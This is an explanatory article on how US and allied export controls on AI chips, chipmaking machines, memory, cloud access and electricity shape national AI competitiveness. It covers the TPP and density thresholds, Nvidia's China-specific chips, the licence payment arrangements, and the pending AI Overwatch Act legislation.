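# Export restrictions on semiconductors, GPUs, cloud access and energy allocation as instruments for shaping national AI competitiveness

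## Computing power, the chip supply chain and export control law

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. A government can therefore influence how much AI a country builds and runs by controlling four inputs: advanced chips, the machines and memory that chipmakers need, rented time in data centres, and electric power. The United States uses the first three mainly against China. Its broad restrictions date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Governments mostly use electricity policy at home, to increase computing power. All four inputs affect national AI competitiveness, meaning how capable a country's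 AI systems are and how much work they can do for it in a given time.

### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple calculations at once. Modern AI models consist largely of multiplications and additions on large arrays of numbers. Most of these operations are independent, so thousands can run in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are a more specialised alternative. Engineers rate AI chips by how many arithmetic operations they can perform per second. Halving the precision (the number of bits in each number) roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

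Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model. Every question to a chatbot requires inference, as does every step an AI agent takes in a longer task.

The length of a training run depends on how many chips a developer has. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If developers get 40% of that in practice, 100,000 H100s would finish the run in about 145 days, and 10,000 would take about four years. A developer short of chips can still train models, but it has to train smaller ones or wait longer.

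The computing power ("compute") used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by the same organisation's count. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data and, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* points out, run the experiments that lead to better methods. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a breakdown of the growth in training compute in which about 40% came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. Roughly two thirds of the growth therefore came from hardware, which a foreign government can withhold.

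Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, told Welch and Schneider (2023), in *AI Compute 101*, that better algorithms had contributed about as much as extra compute to progress in image recognition. But algorithms spread through papers and people, so they are hard to stop at a border. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for governing compute instead: large training runs need conspicuous buildings that use a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count computing operations.

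### The supply chain

Chips start with a design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei draw up circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software and fit each design to a particular factory's production process. A leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide.

Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines, which shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. Once developed, the photoresist shields part of the surface while the factory etches away the rest. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists advanced chipmaking machines, electronic design automation (EDA)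 software and photoresist among the inputs over which the United States and its partners together hold a monopoly.

Fabrication repeats the printing and etching layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. Small defects ruin chips, so a factory's yield (the share of its chips that work) matters as much as the number of wafers it processes. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Huawei's chips are the main exception. US controls have restricted the company's access to TSMC, and it now depends on a separate manufacturing chain around the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

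A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so makers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside it. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. Packaging joins the memory and processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places both on a thin silicon wiring layer, which allows far denser connections than conventional packaging.

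The scarcest component of AI chips changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main bottleneck, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two thirds of the component cost of leading US AI chips by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. Processor wafers constrained output less, because the four leading US designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge supply and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. The effect of an export control on one component can therefore vary greatly from year to year.

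After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Many firms can do this work. Data centre operators then connect the racks so that thousands of chips can share one job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the example of xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips. Finally, the data centre needs power. One modern chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice what its chips alone would draw.

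### An account of national compute

The usable compute of a country is the number of chips it holds, times the performance of each chip, times utilisation, capped by the electricity available, plus whatever its developers rent abroad. In symbols:

*C* = min(*N*, *W* / *w*) × *P* × *U* + *R*

- *N* is the number of AI chips in the country.
- *W* is the electric power available to data centres and *w* the power each chip needs, overheads included, so *W* / *w* is the number of chips the country can run.
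- *P* is the peak performance of a chip.
- *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak which developers actually get.
- *R* is usable compute abroad, which developers reach over a network (remote access).

This formula is crude because it does not subtract domestic chips that foreigners rent. It also treats 10,000 chips in one cluster as equal to 10,000 chips spread among fifty owners, which is roughly right for inference but wrong for training a large model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so *R* can be large.

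| Instrument | Term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exported chips | *N*, *P* | Foreign buyers get fewer chips, or weaker ones |
| Controls on chipmaking machines and memory | *N*, *P* | Domestic factories make fewer chips, or weaker ones |
| Restrictions on cloud rental | *R* | Developers lose access to chips in other countries |
| Allocation of electricity | *W* | Data centres can run more chips, or fewer |

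Chip controls can lower utilisation by pushing developers onto hardware with less mature software, though no instrument acts on utilisation directly. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) lists software among the things Huawei must improve, because it determines how much of a chip's performance developers can use. The paper also multiplies Huawei's chip output by performance per chip to estimate its total compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

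Because the terms multiply, a country can try to make up for weak chips with more of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can do this by using four or ten times as many chips, since AI is a parallel problem. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* is a reply to him. On the account above, Huang's argument holds only if the country can both get the extra chips and power them. Controls on machines and memory make the extra chips harder to get. Rhodium judges that electricity does not constrain China's AI data centres, whereas energy supply and transmission are the main constraints on expansion elsewhere.

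The disadvantage of being unable to buy AI chips grows over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so recent sales always account for most of the world's stock. If that rate held, a country that kept every chip it owned but added none would lose more than half its share of world computing power each year.

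### H100-equivalents

The usual unit for adding up the computing power of different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak rate at which one Nvidia H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as about 2.3 million H100e. The database bases the comparison on 8-bit arithmetic because it is now widespread in both inference and training. US law uses a different measure, total processing performance, which also accounts for the bit length of each operation, but the two measures usually give similar ratios between chips.

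H100e measures a chip's theoretical peak speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Both matter a lot for inference, where a processor often waits for data. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that includes them. Li applied it to world chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6 times. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and plenty of fast memory can do much more inference than its H100e rating suggests. This complicates comparisons between countries, because export rules push sellers to change the balance between arithmetic and memory in the chips they offer.

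The counts are uncertain as well. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, and most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Its figures cover delivered chips, some of which are not yet installed. Comparisons in H100e can distinguish a tenfold gap from a twofold one, but they are too imprecise to resolve a difference of 20%.

### Quality of models and quantity of work

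National AI competitiveness depends on the quality of a country's best model and on how much AI work its economy can run, and a country can do well on one and badly on the other. Quality depends on a few large training runs, experiments and ideas, while quantity depends on inference capacity across the whole economy. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on. A country with enough compute to develop one excellent model may therefore have far too little for a hundred million people, or a few million software agents, to use it all day.

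Rhodium says Chinese developers have stayed near the frontier by improving algorithms, evading export controls, exploiting gaps in them, and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These methods help much less with the quantity of computing power. China's State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration of the economy and society by 2027, a target that Rhodium calls vague. The country's data centres already struggle to meet demand. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that worldwide demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

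Benchmark scores are a poor test of whether export controls work, because controls could limit how much work a rival's AI can do even if its best model is only a few months behind the leader's. But a country that can run more AI may eventually build better models too, since AI now helps to develop AI.

### How US export control law works

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Their basic tool is the licence requirement, which bars an item from going to a given place, user or use without government permission. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

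The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive goods into numbered entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October, added entry 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and components that contain them, so an exporter cannot escape the control by putting the chip in a server. Separate entries cover related software and technical knowledge.

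Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into groups. China is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, while A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other partners. Exporters can still ship an item that needs a licence if officials approve the application, so the effect of the requirement depends largely on how officials review applications. For most items under the October 2022 chip control, BIS set a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. It promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items bound for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country.

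Some controls depend on who the customer is or how the item will be used. Suppliers need a licence to send specified items to organisations on the Entity List. BIS widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including four linked to supercomputers that BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work. It also restricted certain items for any supercomputer in China and required licences for US persons who support the production of certain advanced chips there, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for. BIS can act faster by writing to individual companies. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, mentions notices to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, weeks before the general rule.

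These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States, because most AI chips are made in Taiwan. DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that, under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR can also apply to goods from other countries if they are the "direct product" of US technology, software or manufacturing equipment. In October 2022, BIS created two new versions of the rule, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and expanded a third that applies to certain organisations on the Entity List.

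Suppose a chip designer headquartered in Shanghai wants a factory in Taiwan to make its new AI chip, and neither company is American. If the chip is powerful enough to fall under the control and the designer used US design software covered by the rule, the designer needs a US licence to send the design out of China. If it sends the design without one, the factory may not lawfully make the chip, because the EAR forbid anyone to deal further in technology that left without a required licence. US legal reach therefore lasts only as long as chipmakers have no good substitute for American software and machines.

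### The stated aims of the October 2022 controls

In the background section of its rule, BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and decisions, improve autonomous military systems, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens without regard for basic rights. Thompson Hine's *BIS Implements Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) also reports that the agency wanted to limit China's ability to make such chips as well as buy them. The background section does not state an aim of slowing China's economy or protecting American firms' market share, though it cites China's intention to lead the world in AI by 2030 and acknowledges that chipmaking equipment has great commercial value. The controls have an economic effect because they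 are broad. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to defence, makes it hard to tell which items will end up in military hands. It therefore restricted chips by performance and destination, without requiring proof of a military buyer, so Chinese companies building chatbots need a licence for the same chips as a weapons laboratory.

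## Performance limits on exported AI chips

The US Commerce Control List sets numerical performance limits on exported AI chips, and exporters must be able to tell whether a chip reaches those limits before they know who will buy it. BIS therefore based the limits on peak speeds and physical dimensions, which a manufacturer can work out from the design. This makes the rules easy to apply, but it also lets manufacturers design chips that fall just short of the limits, as Nvidia has done repeatedly for the Chinese market.

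### Total processing performance

The main legal measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP* = 2 × *M* × *b*

- *M* is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations.
- *b* is the length in bits of the numbers involved.

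Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,830. If the results differ, the highest one counts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation ignores the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, which chip companies often include in their advertised figures.

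### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips with a bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The rule set out the TPP calculation, but BIS only named it a year later. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a link bandwidth of 600 GB/s, so BIS had set the limits at or just below an existing product's specifications.

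The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It made the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 also lost most of the H100's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use much more than AI does. Both chips kept the full low-precision arithmetic speed that AI depends on. Nvidia could still sell the H800 to Chinese companies without a licence, even though its TPP was 3.3 times the limit.

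Slower links make training harder. Developers split a large model and its data among thousands of chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step. If the results arrive late, the processors sit idle. Engineers can reduce this idle time by sending less data or by calculating while data is in transit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it compensated for their limited bandwidth by improving how it divided the work among them. The 2022 rule therefore lowered chip utilisation somewhat and added engineering work for Chinese developers, but it barely reduced the arithmetic capacity they could buy.

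### The 2023 limits and performance density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that replaced the four paragraphs of the original chip entry with two simpler ones. The rule, which took effect on 17 November, dropped the link bandwidth criterion, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. This ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, a law firm's summary, explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer divided an 800 mm² processor with a TPP of 16,000 into eight chips of 100 mm², each would have a TPP of 2,000 and pass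 a limit of 4,800. But each would still have a density of 20, the same as the original processor, so a density limit that covered the original would also cover the smaller chips. BIS counts only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

These are the 2023 limits for data centre chips bound for China:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
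|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Licence required, or prior notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Licence required, or prior notice to BIS |
| All other combinations | | No licence required for performance |

When two rows apply, the stricter one governs. The A100 has a density of about 6.0, again just above the higher limits. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the lower band covers less powerful chips that developers could still use to train large AI systems.

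Licence applications for shipments to China still face a presumption of denial. For most other destinations covered by the rule, BIS presumes approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the restriction by ordering chips through a foreign subsidiary. The prior-notice route is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting Chinas Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, it covers data centre chips in the lower band and consumer-grade chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

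BIS received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Others asked for more time between a rule's announcement and the date it takes effect. BIS answered that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. Any published limit creates a version of this problem, because buyers can use it to decide what to order before the next revision.

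### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which it built on the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100. It can perform 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

*TPP* = 148 × 16 = 2,368

*Performance density* = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The factor of 2 is left out because the 148 trillion already counts multiplications and additions separately. The H20's TPP puts it in the range where the density limit is 3.2, and its density is below that. At a TPP of 2,400, the limit would have dropped to 1.6. The H20's TPP was 1.3% below that threshold, so Nvidia could sell the chip without a licence or even a notice.

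The H20 was close to the most powerful chip of its type that the rule left unrestricted. Lithography machines can print an area of at most about 858 mm² at once. Even at that size, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would have a density of 2.8, well over the limit of 1.6, so no chip made from a single piece of silicon could reach 2,400 and remain unrestricted. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needed at least 750 mm² of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. The rule thus gave Nvidia an incentive to take a very large processor and disable most of its arithmetic capacity.

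The table shows how Nvidia changed each chip's specifications to suit the rules in force.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Start of licence requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | 2022 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 |
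| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | From launch |

An H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20. But the H20 has the same link bandwidth, since BIS no longer limited it, and its memory is larger and faster.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Language models produce text one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters (the internal numbers set by training) from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so when serving one user it can generate at most 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second, compared with about 48 for an H100. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for more than 2,000 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle about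 97% of the time.

Operators usually serve many users together, so the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to everyone's next token. By the same rough calculation, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with about 295 for the H100. The H100 can therefore produce much more text when demand is high enough to fill large batches. It is also much better at training and at processing long prompts, which use a lot of arithmetic for each byte read. In practice, however, the chip must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, which adds memory traffic and helps the H20. In long conversations, the H20 can match or outperform the H100, even though the H100 has almost seven times its TPP.

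Omitting memory bandwidth made sense for BIS because, as Baker McKenzie reports, the 2023 revision was meant to cover chips for AI training, and arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for training. Arithmetic speed became a worse measure of a chip's value as inference grew, especially once developers began to sell models that write long chains of reasoning before answering.

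A 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it does not cover memory packaged with a processor. An H20 could therefore enter China with the kind of memory that a supplier could not ship there separately.

### The H20 licence requirement and the 15% payment

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It therefore restricted chips by bandwidth, which the published formula left out, although BIS did not change the formula. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and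 purchase commitments because it had designed the H20 solely for the Chinese market.

The government reversed course that summer. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Later that month, Nvidia reported that it had received some licences but that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. Few sales followed, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20.

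Within about four months, the H20 went from needing no licence to being effectively banned, and then to being available for a fee, although its specifications had not changed.

### The H200 rule

Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800, and it has faster memory.

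BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It would now review licence applications case by case, rather than presume denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule did not raise the limits above which a chip needs a licence, but it made memory bandwidth part of a published test for whole AI chips. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, falls just under both thresholds, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them.

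Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- The chip must be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed to fill them.
- The total TPP of a product's shipments to China may not exceed half the total shipped to US customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

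The supply conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Senator Jim Banks that would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a local broadcaster's copy of the senator's announcement, describes the January rule as incorporating the bill's core principles. Under the volume condition, China is allowed to buy more chips of a given model as Americans buy more of them. Beijing initially blocked imports of the H200, so US permission did not immediately lead to shipments.

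### The legality of the payments

Trade lawyers and members of Congress objected that the government may not sell export licences. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and so did not reflect the services exporters used. A payment of 15% of revenue also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

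When reporters asked about the 15% payment in August 2025, the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Defenders could argue that a payment is not a tax if a company agrees to it, though a company that cannot otherwise get a licence has little choice. They could also argue that the Constitution's Export Clause does not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, since those never leave a US state. The statutory ban on fees would still apply to those chips, because it covers goods wherever they are made.

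For the H200, the government presented the payment as an import tariff. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt. Exported H200s first travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, so the government collects the money when they enter the country and does not charge for the licence or the export.

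The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the first arrangement because the Constitution allows tariffs on imports. But chips that pass through the United States still leave from a state, so critics can argue that a tariff on goods that enter only to leave again is in substance an export tax. Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest standing to sue, but they have good commercial reasons not to.

### The size of the performance gap

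Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chip that Nvidia may export under these rules with the B300, its most powerful data centre chip of 2025, which has a TPP of about 56,000. When the H20 was the best exportable chip, the B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high. Permission to export the H200 reduced that ratio to 3.54. The ratio is also 3.54 for the H800, the best chip exportable under the October 2022 limits, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. Measured by TPP, the H200 decision therefore reversed the whole effect of the 2023 revision on the best exportable chip.

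The gap in value for money also narrowed. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. A Chinese buyer who can get H200s receives about twice as much TPP for the same money as one who buys H20s.

These ratios depend heavily on the choice of measure. The B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, at which it is exceptionally fast. At 8 bits, its TPP is roughly 36,000, which reduces the gaps to about 15-fold for the H20 and 2.3-fold for the H200. The B300's memory bandwidth, 8,000 GB/s, is only twice that of the H20, so the restriction was far milder for work that depends on reading memory than a 23.6-fold gap suggests. The calculation also assumes that the controls work and that China has no comparable chips of its own. It compares single chips and does not measure a country's total computing power.

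A fixed limit becomes more restrictive as technology advances. By the same paper's estimate, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. If that continued and the limits stayed the same, the gap between the best chip in the United States and the best exportable one would double at the same rate. The H200 decision interrupted this widening by allowing China to buy a chip that first shipped in 2024. To keep the gap constant, the government would have to raise the limits regularly, and each increase would be a political decision.

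### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is trying to take part of that decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would write the existing ban on selling the most advanced chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes the banned products as "Blackwell-caliber chips". The act would prevent the president from allowing Blackwell sales as he allowed H200 sales, but it would not immediately reduce Chinese computing power, because Nvidia is already barred from selling Blackwell chips to China.

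For less advanced chips, the version Banks announced in July 2026 would turn parts of the H200 rule into law. The Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a proposed export would not reduce US supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. The department could not issue blanket approvals.

A separate House bill of the same name was stricter. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill's triggers included the 2023 thresholds for TPP and density, along with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more. The H20 has almost three times that bandwidth, so this test would have closed the gap that Nvidia used. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences for the covered exports. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that Congress would have had 30 days to review each proposed licence and could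 have blocked it by joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. However, the president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way.

The act is part of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason the week before.

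Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026. It includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking exported chips) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the package would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. They cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that it would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

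As of 9 December 2026, the bill had not become law. The House could vote on it that week, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the previous defence bill. Support for restrictions grew in both parties after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about the diversion of the company's chips to China.

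## Controls on chipmaking machines and memory

Limits on exported AI chips lose their effect once China can make comparable chips itself. The United States and its allies therefore also restrict the machines and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese manufacturers need. These controls can last longer than limits on finished chips, which need regular revision as technology advances. A machine that only one company in the world can build remains unavailable until somebody copies it, which can take decades. Keeping one key machine out of a factory also has a larger effect than stopping one smuggled chip, because it prevents the production of every chip that the machine would have made over its working life.

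That long working life also weakens controls that arrive late, because machines bought before a ban go on making chips after it.

### Lithography and repeated patterning

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lenses:

*d* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

- *d* is half the distance from one line to the next.
- *λ* is the wavelength of the light.
- *NA* is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lenses gather.
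- *k* depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25. About 0.3 is realistic.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm). These immersion machines have a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The formula gives *d* ≈ 43 nm, so the closest lines they can print in one pass repeat about every 86 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33, which gives *d* ≈ 12 nm and lines about every 25 nm. The finest wiring on a "7 nm" chip repeats roughly every 40 nm, so only an EUV machine can print it in one pass. (The "7 nm" is a generation label and no longer measures any part of the chip.)

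Factories without EUV compensate by multipatterning, in which they print one set of lines and then add more sets in the gaps. Each pass takes machine time, needs alignment to within a few nanometres and can introduce new errors. Suppose 99.5% of chips survive each pass. With 20 critical layers, 90% of chips survive if each layer takes one pass, and 74% if each takes three. Three passes per layer also require about three times as much lithography capacity for those layers.

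Epoch AI expects SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to get no further than a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade, and it doesn't expect China to make advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

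### Why defects make large chips costly

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to catch one. The simplest model of yield is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² with an assumed yield of 70%. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, yields fall quickly with size:

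| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Each die of the Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Each die of the Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and its successor, the Ascend 950, both join two dies in one package. By this calculation, the 950's smaller dies give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because of yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The calculation overstates the losses in one respect, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

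### Dutch and Japanese controls

American rules alone could not keep chipmaking machines from China, because many of the best come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). After imposing its own controls in October 2022, Washington persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten theirs. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines that September.

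American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment do not match. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the United States routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its controls on the understanding that their own governments will act. Those governments often follow about six months later, or never. Meanwhile, Chinese factories rush to order years' worth of machines, and American suppliers cannot compete for the orders. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matching controls on re-exports, so a machine could reach China through a third country. Some SMIC plants could also still receive ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which can make 7 nm-class chips, though slowly.

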